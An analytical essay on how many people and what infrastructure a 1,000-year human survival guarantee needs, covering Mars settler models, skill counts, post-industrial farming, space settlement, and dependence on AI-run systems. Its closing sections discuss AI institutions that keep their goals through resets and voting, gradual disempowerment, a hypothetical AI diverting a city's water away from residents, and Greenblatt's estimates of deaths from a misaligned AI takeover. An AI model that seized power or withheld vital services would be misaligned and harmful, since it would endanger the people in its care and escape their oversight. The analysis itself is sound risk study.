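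Living together reduces the work per person, because 100 people can share one oxygen plant. Salotti divides the hours for each activity by a sharing factor, n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α is usually between 0 and 1. For managing the air, α is 0.7, so each of 100 settlers does about a 25th of the work that a lone settler would. For agriculture, α is only 0.3, because more people need more food, so each does about a quarter of a lone settler's work. The settlement can survive if each person's total hours, after sharing, do not exceed their available working time.

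With 110 settlers, his figures add up to about 6,800 hours each, nearly half of them for social activities. He reports that 110 is the smallest group with enough time. Marin and Beluffi's figure of 98 founders is close only by coincidence, because it depends on finding unrelated partners.

### An error in the working time

To estimate how much time people have for work, Salotti assumes that they spend 10 hours out of 24 (41.7%) sleeping, eating and washing. He reduces that 41.7% by a quarter to account for young children and others who can do less work, and concludes that 31.25% of the group's time is available for work.

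This is an error, because 41.7% is the share of time when people can't work. The other 58.3% is available, and three-quarters of that is 43.75%. With this correction, each settler has about 7,200 working hours in a Martian year instead of 5,150, so fewer people are needed.

Neither percentage exactly reproduces the published minimum of 110 settlers. With the hours and sharing factors in his tables, 31.25% gives about 250 and 43.75% gives 93. Using 41.7% without the deduction for children gives about 107, so he may have left out that step. The sharing factors affect the result more than this error does. If every factor he gives as a range were at its lowest value, the minimum would be about 400 even with the corrected working time.

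A settlement of 110 would also have little spare labor. If an accident killed 20 people, the survivors would have slightly more work than they had time to do, and leaving some of it undone might lead to more deaths.

A more serious weakness is that the model treats everyone's hours as interchangeable. By its figures, the entire chemical industry of a 110-person settlement would need the labour of 11 people working ordinary full-time hours on Earth. Fewer than four would make all the solar cells, and another four or so would make all the clothes, including spacesuits. Salotti assumes that they could do this work without computers or robots, though he admits that solar cells and spacesuits would be difficult to make. Purifying silicon and turning it into working cells requires several kinds of expertise, and the model cannot show whether any is missing.

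*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* reached its minimum of 22 people by leaving out most of this work. Its colonists start with 156 weeks of food, and a shuttle is due every 78 weeks with enough for another 78, which is about 18 tonnes for 22 people. The shuttle may also bring four new settlers. The paper assumes that the colony produces food, air and water locally, but its results section says the colony produced none. If so, a colony that lost its shuttle would starve after about three years. The minimum is also unreliable, because colonies that started with 26 and 38 people failed the test that 22 passed.

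### Counting skills

The science fiction writer Charles Stross asked in *Insufficient Data* (2010) how many people it takes to maintain our current technology, and put the lower limit at 100 million. He suggested that civil aviation alone might need half a million people with specialised skills, which would be every worker in the single city if half its residents had jobs. He also thought that designing and building a spacesuit takes hundreds of people, if not thousands.

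His upper limit, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, is about one billion, roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed in reply that people in a world of one billion, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer than they are now, partly because even very poor countries often supply valuable raw materials.

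Another economist, John Quiggin (posting as John Q, 2025), points out in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* that the rich countries of the OECD once made nearly everything a modern economy needs, apart from some raw materials. Their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980, so he treats a billion as more than enough. He also makes a rough calculation for the United States, assuming a population of 400 million. Trade is about a fifth of its output, so perhaps 100 million people abroad produce its imports, and another 100 million might supply those workers, for a total of 600 million.

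The OECD argument is fairly convincing for the technology of 1980, but today's electronics rely heavily on factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China, none of which belonged to the OECD then. The American calculation is weaker because it measures trade by value, and an expensive machine can stop for lack of a cheap imported part. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) also suggests that the United States might keep most of its industry running without trade because it makes so many different things, but the paper assumes this for its study of food supply and does not test it.

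Quiggin cites a projection in which the world's population halves every century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. If the decline continued at that rate, the population would fall below Stross's lower limit of 100 million around 2730, well within a 1,000-year guarantee.

### Training and spare parts

These larger figures come from economies where nobody tried to manage with as few people as possible, so they don't prove that a smaller economy would fail. But there are good reasons why modern industry needs far more people than Salotti's estimates of working hours suggest.

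One is training. Stross imagines a speciality that needs only 500 people. If they work for 25 years on average, 20 new people have to qualify every year, and others have to teach them. A population of 100 million with half its people in work could fill 100,000 specialities of that size. The city could fill 1,000, and each of the ten communities could fill ten.

Smaller groups of specialists would allow more specialities but make training harder to sustain. A group of 50 would need two recruits a year, while a group of five would need one every five years. A teacher in the smaller group might give the course only four or five times in a career.

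Readers of Farrell's blog post on lost skills made guesses that varied as widely as the published estimates. One thought that fewer than 1,000 people could sustain an industrial society, because a small university's engineering and mathematics departments cover most of the knowledge such a society would need. Another thought that a modern medical school alone takes about two million people to support. The first reader seems to have confused knowing how to make things with having enough people to make them.

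Stross notes that the crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could carry all the tools and skills needed to maintain it, which is impossible with an airliner. Machines that last a long time can also be especially hard for a small population to replace. Suppose a community of 10,000 has four large electrical transformers that last 40 years each. It would need a new one only every ten years, so its transformer builders would get little practice, and some would retire between one job and the next. With as many transformers per person, a population of 100 million would need 1,000 a year, enough to keep a factory busy. Four spares in a warehouse would give the community another 40 years, but the guarantee might have to last 1,000 years.

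| Level of technology | People needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging and simple farming | Hundreds to a few thousand | Past populations |
| Pre-industrial farming with crafts | About 2,000 to 8,000 | 30 to 100 trades, with five people in each |
| Simplified industry on Mars | About 90 to 400 | Salotti's hours, with the corrected working time |
| Current industry | 100 million to one billion | Stross's range |

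*Rough estimates of the population needed at each level.*

The Mars estimate is lower than the one for medieval crafts, which is a good reason to doubt it. Stross's range is probably too high for survival, since people can live without airliners. If a simplified industry had 10,000 specialities with 50 people in each, and half the population worked, it would need one million people, as many as live in the city. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have listed the specialities such an industry would need.

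People living on farmland can fall back on simpler technology if they can't keep modern industry going, but the people in the shelter don't have that option because their air supply depends on machines.

### Food without industry

A society can fall back on farming only if its farms can feed everyone without fuel or factories. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen to harvests after a worldwide loss of electricity, which a solar storm, a cyberattack or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might cause. It covers four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat.

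They divided the world's farmland into small squares and measured how yields varied with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they recalculated the yields with the supplies that would be left. In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel for their tractors, but fertiliser and pesticides fall by about 90%, and irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops. After the first year, farmers have no tractors, pesticides or synthetic fertiliser. Cattle pull the ploughs, one for every five hectares, and their manure supplies about 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

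| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss once supplies run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

*Average worldwide fall in yields in the model of Moersdorf and colleagues.*

Averaged over both stages, Africa loses about 26%. Parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses less because its farmers use fewer of these supplies. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* likewise finds that the most productive regions are the most exposed. Putting the ten communities on the best modern farmland might therefore expose them to the largest losses.

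The real losses could be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had too little data to include improved crop varieties, which they say probably makes the loss look smaller. Their model is also based partly on data from places where people already farm without machines and have suitable tools, trained animals and years of experience. Farmers who had just lost their tractors would have none of these. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is hard to believe.

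*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) assumes a larger fall, to pre-industrial yields about 60% below today's. It still calculates that farms could meet 115% of human needs if people halved food waste and stopped using edible crops for biofuel and animal feed. The paper's round figures suggest an even thinner margin. It puts current production at about 3.8 billion tonnes of dry food a year, and 40% of that is only just above the 1.5 billion tonnes people eat.

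The food would also be in the wrong places. North America could provide 5,500 kilocalories per person a day and Europe only 1,300. Cole and colleagues therefore assume that 440 million people, about the population of the European Union, would leave Europe and Africa on wind-powered ships, mostly for North America. Stored food would last only about four months on average. Cole and colleagues leave economics and politics for later work, so their result shows only what might be physically possible.

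Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, consider an even worse case, in which the sky also darkens. People would press edible juice from leaves, grow mushrooms on logs and move hardy crops to the tropics. The paper concludes that everyone could eat with minimal advance preparation, but describes its calculations as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

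North Korea, for example, was not self-sufficient despite having more than 20 million people and an official policy of self-reliance. Its farms depended on cheap fuel and fertiliser from its allies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, those supplies shrank and harvests fell. Floods and government policy made the shortage worse, and the famine of the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The city would have enough people to farm without machines. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that one farmer working this way can grow four hectares of wheat, enough for about 20 people. At that rate, a million people would need 50,000 farmers, 200,000 hectares and, with one animal for every five hectares, 40,000 working cattle. The estimate seems generous, since pre-industrial farming usually took most of the population, but the city could supply even several hundred thousand farmers. It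 is more likely to run short of land, cattle, ploughs and seed than of workers. Residents would also need food while the first crop grew, and a year's supply for the whole city would be about 250,000 tonnes of grain.

The ten communities can already feed themselves, but if one relied on tractors and synthetic fertiliser, a 48% fall in its wheat harvest would leave it short of food unless it normally grew almost twice what it ate. It could grow that much, store several years of food, or farm without tractors and synthetic fertiliser from the start.

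### Fewer people, more dependence

Automation could greatly reduce the number of people modern industry needs. If an AI system could do the work of 500 specialists, the population would not have to train 20 new ones every year. Flexible machines might also make one transformer a decade without a permanent workforce. A reader of Quiggin's post guessed that, with the right automation, 500,000 to one million people could support an advanced civilisation. He gave no calculation, but the idea is plausible, and such a society would be very like the single city.

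The machines would need parts and repairs too. Salotti asks whether computers and robots would save settlers more time than they took to make and maintain. A reader of Farrell's post suggested starting with tools that can copy themselves, but accepted that the settlers would eventually need a computer chip factory. Nobody has built an industrial system that makes all its own parts without people.

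Even perfect automation would create a new danger. If machines in Salotti's settlement did a share of all the work outside the social domain and needed no human upkeep, the number of settlers needed, calculated with the corrected working time, would fall quickly as that share rose.

| Share of the work done by machines | Settlers needed | Work per settler if the machines stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | No change |
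| Half | About 35 | 1.5 times the available time |
| 90% | 7 | 3 times the available time |

*The effect of automation in Salotti's model, with the corrected working time.*

Seven settlers would have enough time while the machines ran, but far too little if the machines stopped. Their numbers also couldn't grow fast enough to help, since even at Pitcairn's rate of population growth they would need about 70 years to reach 93.

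A guarantor should therefore base the minimum population on the work people would have to do if the automation failed, whoever controls it. The city would need enough farmers, tools and land for a million people to feed themselves. The shelter could not meet this standard.

The ten communities could use automation more safely for things they can live without for a while, such as new turbines. They could also specialise and trade, since together they have room for about 100 specialities of 500 people each, compared with ten in a single community. But if one community made all the iron tools, its loss would leave the other nine without ploughs. Each should keep its own blacksmiths and grow its own food, even if trade or machines could supply tools and food with less work.

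## Settlements beyond Earth

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be better protected from a disaster on Earth than any island or bunker, but much harder to keep running. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, presents settling Mars as its reason for existing. In its 2026 share prospectus, quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, the company calls reliance on one planet a "single point of failure".

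### Which disasters would stay on Earth

Asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and nuclear winters kill mostly by ruining Earth's climate and harvests, which people on Mars would not share. Most pandemics would also stay on Earth. In NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*, Musk says the trip takes six months to Mars and two days to the Moon. If a disease caused no symptoms for three months, they would therefore appear on the way to Mars, but lunar settlers would need a long quarantine.

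Other threats could reach settlements in space. A war on Earth could spread to settlements owned by the warring states, and an attacker might need only to puncture a dome or cut the power. A hostile AI could send spacecraft, or attack computers by radio within minutes. A faulty update to shared software could reach Mars as easily as it could reach all ten communities.

| Threat | Refuge elsewhere on Earth | Independent settlement on Mars |
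|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, eruption or nuclear winter | Helps if it has enough food | Unaffected |
| Pandemic | Helps if it closes in time | The flight acts as a quarantine |
| War | Helps if nobody attacks it | Helps if nobody attacks it |
| Hostile AI | Little help | Little help, perhaps some delay |
| Shared software or parts | No help unless it has its own | No help unless it has its own |

*What each kind of separation adds.*

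A settlement beyond Earth would add little protection against natural disasters over the next 1,000 years. Judging by the record of the genus *Homo*, natural causes have at most about a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity in that time, so even a settlement certain to survive them all could lower the risk of extinction by no more than that. Over a million years, it could lower the risk far more. In about a billion years, people would have to leave Earth anyway because the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable.

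For a 1,000-year guarantee, then, the case for settling space depends on disasters that people cause. A settlement on Mars would ensure survival only if such a disaster killed everyone on Earth, including people in bunkers and on remote islands, without reaching Mars. An engineered pandemic is probably the most plausible example.

### If the ships stopped

To guarantee human survival, a settlement would have to live on even if ships from Earth stopped coming for good. Musk has used the same test in his talks. The settlement would have to manage without deliveries of food, medicines and spare parts, and without new settlers, so this test is stricter than Salotti's, which is whether settlers have enough time to do the work their survival requires.

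A settlement that can't survive without supplies from Earth adds little to a guarantee of human survival, because any catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth would also stop the supply ships. Suppose that, without supplies, the settlement had a 1% chance of a fatal breakdown each year. It would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. The risk would probably rise each year as spare parts ran out.

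The one exception is that settlers with ten years of supplies could wait out a nuclear winter and then return to Earth. They would need a working ship, fuel and a way to land without help from the ground. People in a bunker could wait just as long and would need none of these to get out.

Supporters of settlement can reply that settlers would make heavy things such as water tanks themselves, and import only small, complicated ones such as computer chips. A few tonnes of chips might last for decades. This would give them time to build a chip factory, but the settlement would not pass the test until the factory worked.

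Repairs might also take more work than people expect. Hein and colleagues estimate that a starship for at least 100,000 people would need several components repaired or replaced every second. At three a second, that would be about 95 million a year, or nearly 1,000 for each resident. A Mars base could be simpler than a starship, but it would also have to keep its air from escaping at all times.

Moving the shelter to Mars would protect its 500 people from an asteroid that hit Earth, but not from a failure of their own machinery. If one of the ten communities moved there, it would lose its main advantage, which is being able to fall back on simple farming outdoors.

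### Musk's million

In a 2017 paper, Musk wrote that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need at least one million people, according to Fortune (2017), and he envisaged ships that carried 100 passengers each. Moving a million people would therefore take 10,000 passenger flights. He proposed reaching that population in 40 to 100 years, according to The Planetary Society's *A million people in 40 to 100 years* (2016). Because ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, about 220 to 540 passenger ships would have to leave each time. The city would also need "millions of tonnes of cargo", according to SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond*.

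A million people would match the earlier guess for a simplified industry, but Stross's lower limit for current technology is 100 million. A settlement on Mars would also need industries that Earth does not, because people there would have to manufacture their air.

Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's board will grant Musk a billion shares if the company reaches a series of market values and there is a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants". The condition doesn't require the colony to be independent, so a city of a million that still needed chips from Earth could meet it and fail the stopped-ships test.

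Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, argue in *A City on Mars* (2023) that settlement won't give humanity a useful backup any time soon. They point out that Earth after a nuclear war or extreme climate change would still be a far better place to live than Mars, partly because it would have breathable air.

Supporters can answer that Mars only has to have living people on it when Earth has none, however unpleasant life there is. This is a good answer for a plague that killed everyone and left the air untouched, but a much weaker one for disasters that leave survivors. Anyone who could build a sealed, self-sufficient city on Mars could presumably build one in Antarctica first, for less money and with help nearby.

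The Weinersmiths would rather wait for decades of research and then send a large group of settlers. Musk argues that people should go to Mars while they can, because the ability to get there may not last. But if that ability disappeared early, a half-built settlement would be among the first things to fail.

### Living in a sealed building

No sealed habitat has come close to supporting people for a lifetime. The best-known attempt is Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona where eight people lived for two years from September 1991. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide, and the concrete walls absorbed much of that carbon dioxide before plants could turn it back into oxygen.

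The crew grew about 80% of their food and lost about 16% of their body weight on average. Their farm gave each of them about 250 square metres. At that rate, Musk's million settlers would need 250 square kilometres of sealed farmland, more than four times the area of Manhattan, and would still be short of food. Growing crops on stacked shelves under lamps would take less room but far more electricity.

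Smaller systems have done better. In the Soviet Union's BIOS-3, crews of three recycled nearly all their air and water over a total of six months in 1972 and 1973, though they brought in much of their food. In Lunar Palace 1, in Beijing, two groups of four took turns inside for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. The researchers reported recycling 98.2% of the materials.

If a person uses about 5 kg of food, water and oxygen a day, a 1.8% loss comes to about 33 kg a year, or 33,000 tonnes a year for a million people. Settlers on Mars could replace much of this from ice and from the air, which contains carbon dioxide and some nitrogen. The Moon has ice near its poles but very little carbon or nitrogen, so a lunar city would have to waste much less or depend on imports.

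These tests also lasted two years at most, and each crew could leave if something went wrong. They show that people can recycle air and water for a while, but they don't show that the equipment would last for generations without parts from outside.

### Pregnancy and childhood

A settlement also fails the test if people there can't raise healthy children, and nobody knows whether they can. No human is known to have conceived or given birth in space. In 1979 a Soviet satellite carried male and female rats for about 18 days, and none of the females gave birth, although two may have conceived. Other rats that spent part of their pregnancy in orbit had mostly healthy litters back on Earth. When scientists sent newborn rats up with their mothers in the 1990s, many of the youngest died, partly because the mothers had trouble nursing them.

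Early development looks more promising. The biologist Teruhiko Wakayama and his colleagues produced healthy mice from freeze-dried sperm that had spent almost six years on the International Space Station. They later grew mouse embryos on the station for four days. Fewer developed properly than on Earth, but embryos spun in a centrifuge to imitate Earth's gravity did only slightly better than weightless ones, so weightlessness may not have been the main problem.

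All of this concerns weightlessness, but Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity and the Moon 17%, and nobody has raised a mammal from conception to adulthood at either level. Children's bones and muscles might grow normally there, or too weakly for the children ever to live on Earth. If they grew too weakly, the settlement could keep humanity alive but couldn't resettle Earth. A large rotating station could provide full gravity, but it would have no soil or ice of its own.

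Radiation is easier to deal with because a few metres of soil would block most of it, though families would probably have to live mainly underground. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the surface of Mars, and the dose on the Moon is roughly twice as high. The US limit for a pregnant radiation worker is 5 millisieverts over the whole pregnancy, which a woman without shielding on Mars would pass in about eight days.

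### Deudney's warning

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make extinction more likely. His best-known example is that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. He also expects distant settlements to grow apart from Earth in politics and culture, and eventually become rivals that could attack it.

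The asteroid example is an argument against the technology for moving asteroids more than against settlements. NASA's DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, when nobody lived beyond low Earth orbit. Steering a large asteroid into Earth would take years, and astronomers might detect the attempt.

The argument about rivalry is harder to answer. A settlement that needed supplies from Earth could not risk a war with it, but one able to survive if ships stopped coming could. The independence that makes a settlement useful as a backup therefore also makes it more dangerous. The two planets would have little territory to fight over, but they could still disagree about who was in charge. Inverse reports that SpaceX's 2020 terms for its Starlink internet service indicate that a Mars city would govern itself. That appears to conflict with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries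 responsible for what missions launched from their territory do in space.

Deudney would give up on settlement for the foreseeable future. A guarantor need not go that far, but it should weigh the added risk of war against any protection a settlement provides.

### Plans in late 2026

None of the main programmes has a firm plan for a settlement that would pass the test. In an October update, NASA (2026) said it would test lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027, land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and establish an "enduring human presence" there, as a step towards a first crewed flight to Mars. The base will be near the Moon's south pole. Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) reports that the first robotic launch for the base should come before the end of 2026.

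China aims to land two members of a three-person crew on the Moon before 2030 (Fan and Li, *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, 2026). It has also said it will build a lunar research station with Russia and other partners by about 2035. Its next Mars mission is a robotic attempt to bring back samples around 2028 (China Daily, *From Earth orbit to deep space*, 2026).

SpaceX has the most ambitious plans, though its dates are the least certain. In February 2026 Musk gave the Moon priority over Mars. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Is Pivoting to Build a ‘Self-Growing City’* (2026) quotes him as saying that a city on the Moon might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 on Mars. One reason is that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days. Frequent deliveries would speed up construction, but would also give residents less reason to become self-sufficient.

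By July, Elon Musk hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years, a number he admitted was rather outrageous (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). He expected self-sustaining cities on Mars between 2045 and 2055 (RTTNews, 2026, *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots*). In 2017, he had hoped journeys to Mars could begin as soon as 2023.

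Starship, SpaceX's rocket for settling Mars, first reached orbit in September 2026. In November the launch tower caught the returning upper stage after more than 22 hours in orbit, according to VietNamNet's *SpaceX sẽ làm gì tiếp theo sau kỳ tích Starship vừa lập?* (2026). This is progress towards cheaper transport, but SpaceX still has to show that it can reliably refuel Starship in orbit. The company also acknowledges in its prospectus that much of the technology for a Mars colony does not yet exist at the necessary scale, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Won't Get Paid His New SpaceX Bonus* reports.

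### The cost of protecting one person

A self-sustaining city on Mars looks surprisingly cheap on Musk's figures. Inverse cites his 2019 estimate that it would need about a million tons of cargo. At $100,000 a ton, that comes to $100 billion, or $100,000 for each of a million residents.

But it allows each resident only one ton for a home, a farm and a share of every factory. Hein and colleagues describe a starship design that allows 15 to 150 tonnes per person for the habitat, equipment and supplies. Settlers could make some of this from Martian materials, but only after the first factories arrived.

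| Protection | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| A year's grain, at $300 a tonne | $75 |
| Mars city, one ton of cargo each | $100,000 |
| Mars city, 15 tons of cargo each | $1.5 million |
| Jebari's underground refuge, at the price of a submarine | $13 million |
| The same refuge at ten times the price | $130 million |
| International Space Station, with a crew of seven | More than $14 billion |

*Rough costs. The Mars figures cover only cargo transport, and the grain figure leaves out storage.*

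Jebari's refuge would cost more per person than the hypothetical Mars city because it has only about 150 residents. Its total cost would be $2 billion to $20 billion, so the $100 billion for Mars cargo would pay for five to 50 such refuges. A guarantor cares more about the total because it needs another group likely to survive, not a million more people. The $100,000 in cargo costs for each Mars resident could also buy a year's grain for more than 1,300 people.

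Baum and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of refuges in space by adding them to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for science, politics or profit. If NASA and SpaceX build lunar bases for their own reasons, a guarantor would pay only for extras, such as larger stores and tools for making spare parts. This is a sensible way to start, but those extras may account for most of the cost of independence. A research base also has rotating crews and regular deliveries, and its managers have little reason to prepare it for raising children or for doing without deliveries.

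The best early use of a shared mission might be to breed mice for several generations at Martian gravity, in a centrifuge in orbit. The experiment would cost far less than a settlement and could show whether one has any chance of outlasting its founders.

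## How far survivors may depend on AI-run infrastructure

Settlers on Mars would die soon after their air supply failed. People on Earth could become almost as dependent on AI systems if those systems ran their farms, waterworks and power stations for so long that no human still knew how to run them.

### The switch-off test

One way to measure survivors' dependence on AI-run infrastructure is to imagine that the systems stop tonight. Survivors pass this switch-off test if they can live long enough, on what they have stored and what they can do for themselves, to restart the systems or find another way to meet the same needs.

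The most urgent need sets the time limit for repairs. People usually die after about three days without water and a month or two without food. In a sealed building, carbon dioxide also builds up, because each person breathes out roughly half a cubic metre of it a day. With 100 cubic metres of air per person, about as much as a small flat holds, the gas would make up about 5% of the air after ten days, enough to make people seriously ill. A repair that took a month would come too late, however much food the residents had.

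Nobody knows in advance how long a repair will take, so the result of the test is a probability. The annual hazard is the chance that the systems stop in a given year, multiplied by the chance that people don't recover in time. If the systems stop once every 50 years on average, people must recover in time from at least 1,999 of every 2,000 stoppages to meet Shaffer's standard of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

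Stores keep survivors supplied while a failed system is repaired. If repairs take m days on average and are equally likely to succeed on each day that passes, the chance that a repair takes longer than S days is e^(−S/m). This falls to 1 in 2,000 when S is about 7.6 times m. To keep the risk that low, a system that takes ten days to repair on average needs about 76 days of stores, and one that takes a year needs nearly eight years.

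Some breakdowns may be impossible to repair. If one stoppage in 100 were permanent, survivors would face at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying out each year, however much food they stored, and would have at most an 82% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To improve those odds, they need a fallback, a tested way to meet the same need when the usual system stops.

### Four degrees of dependence

| Degree | Who does the work | What happens if the AI stops |
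|---|---|---|
| Help with a practised fallback | People and AI, with people regularly working alone | Life gets harder, but people can carry on indefinitely |
| Operation with stores | AI | People live until the stores run out, and may restart the systems before then |
| Operation with no fallback | AI | People live for days or weeks, and have to improvise |
| Life support wholly in AI hands | AI, which also controls the air and the equipment | People live for hours or days, and can do nothing |

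*Degrees of dependence, from safest to most dangerous.*

A population can depend on AI more for some needs than for others, and it is only as safe as its least secure vital supply. A town with ten years of grain could not survive for long if an AI pumped all its water and then stopped.

Dependence on AI is most dangerous for the shelter's residents. The city has no tested fallback, but its residents can breathe without help, look for a river and try to operate the machinery. The ten communities already feed themselves, so their arrangement for food is the safest, as long as they keep practising.

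People also need a way to cope with a system that keeps running but stops serving them. If an AI diverted a city's water to cool computers, residents would lack water just as if the pumps had failed, and they would have to get past the AI to reach the valves.

### The argument for independence

The case for requiring a fallback rests on two premises:

1. A survival guarantee should outlast a failure or change of purpose in its guarantor.
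2. People who cannot live without a system inherit its chance of failing.

If both are true, and an AI guarantor runs the systems that keep people alive, then people need a way to live without it.

The question here is whether independence makes extinction less likely. Many people believe self-rule is good in itself, but the argument doesn't assume that. If people would be more likely to survive by depending on a machine that looked after them well, a survival guarantee should let them do so.

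The first premise seems obvious, because a guarantee that ended with its guarantor would fail people when they most needed it. But some people think an AI guarantor could be so reliable that it would almost never fail, and insurance against something that unlikely is worth little.

### Could an AI institution be safer than people?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions made of AI systems could pursue a goal for millions of years. The systems' goals might drift as they learned about the world, so for an important decision the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and give it only the information it needs. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. The systems that did the everyday work would have supervisors, and the institution would often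 reset them to a state it had already tested.

A majority vote could remove random errors. If each of five systems had an independent 1% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But if all five had learned the same mistake in training, they would agree on the wrong answer, and the vote would not expose the mistake.

Such an institution might also survive disasters that people would not. It could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sunlight, and it couldn't catch a disease. But Finnveden and his colleagues point out that an AI civilisation would not need humans. It could therefore survive a catastrophe that killed everyone in its care. The guarantor has to both keep its goal and be good at keeping people alive.

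Finnveden and his colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid, but "more likely than not" is well short of 99%. Their main uncertainty about outside threats is cybersecurity, since a single attack might do worldwide damage if one institution controlled everything. Suppose a guarantor had a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would one day stop it. People who depended on it completely would have at most a 95% chance of survival. A fallback that worked nine times in ten would raise that limit to 99.5%.

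People are unreliable too. They make mistakes, cut maintenance budgets and sometimes sabotage one another's work. Suppose the annual hazard is 1 in 1,000 when people maintain everything themselves and 1 in 10,000 when AI does it.

| Arrangement | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| People alone | 37% |
| AI alone | 90% |
| AI with a fallback, if people could never rebuild the AI | 96% |
| AI with a fallback, if people could soon rebuild the AI | 99% |

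*Assumes that the fallback works nine times in ten when the AI fails.*

On these invented numbers, refusing to let AI do the work and having no fallback would both be serious mistakes. If AI upkeep had a hazard of 1 in 100 million, a fallback would add almost nothing over 1,000 years, but nobody could confirm such a low figure before trusting the system with everyone's lives.

### When systems stop needing people

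The second premise is close to arithmetic, because if people die whenever a system fails them, their annual risk of death is at least as high as the system's annual chance of failing them. That chance depends partly on why the system serves people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did people's work, businesses and states could neglect them without collapsing.

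People could come to depend on AI-run infrastructure without any AI rebelling. A firm might replace its staff with AI to cut costs, and rivals that refused to do the same might go bankrupt. As people lost their wages, they would also lose their influence as customers, and companies would turn to supplying other AI-run businesses. The government could tax those businesses to support everyone else, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or their work. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and the infrastructure that keeps people alive would no longer be maintained.

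Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. Young people might stop training as water engineers years before AI could run a waterworks. A society could therefore lose the skills to run its infrastructure without AI before it became fully dependent on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues draw much of their case from history, including the example of states that live on oil revenue. These states tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they need less from them. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A survival guarantee made while people still had influence might last as Norway's democracy has. But if it relied only on the goodwill of institutions that no longer needed people, it could weaken as people lost influence.

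In that situation, people would need not only to know how to farm but also to have secure rights to land and water and a way to defend those rights.

### What keeping people alive would cost

An AI that had no use for people might still keep them alive because doing so would take few of its resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines that misaligned AIs, which act against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power and are expanding industry very fast. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for people might be enough for the AIs to keep them alive.

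But an AI that cared only slightly about human survival might not preserve anything else. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. Preserving the Earth would take a larger share of resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth.

If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for roughly 15 percentage points of this, the takeover itself for about 5, and AIs that actively want people dead for 4. He expects about half of all people to die on average. These are guesses, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

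The extinction estimate depends heavily on how likely AIs are to care about people at all. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that they would have some small motive to keep people alive and that it would be enough. A reader of his notes put the chance that they would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Greenblatt also says a small motive could fail if the AIs were impatient, or were competing with one another so fiercely that none could risk a delay.

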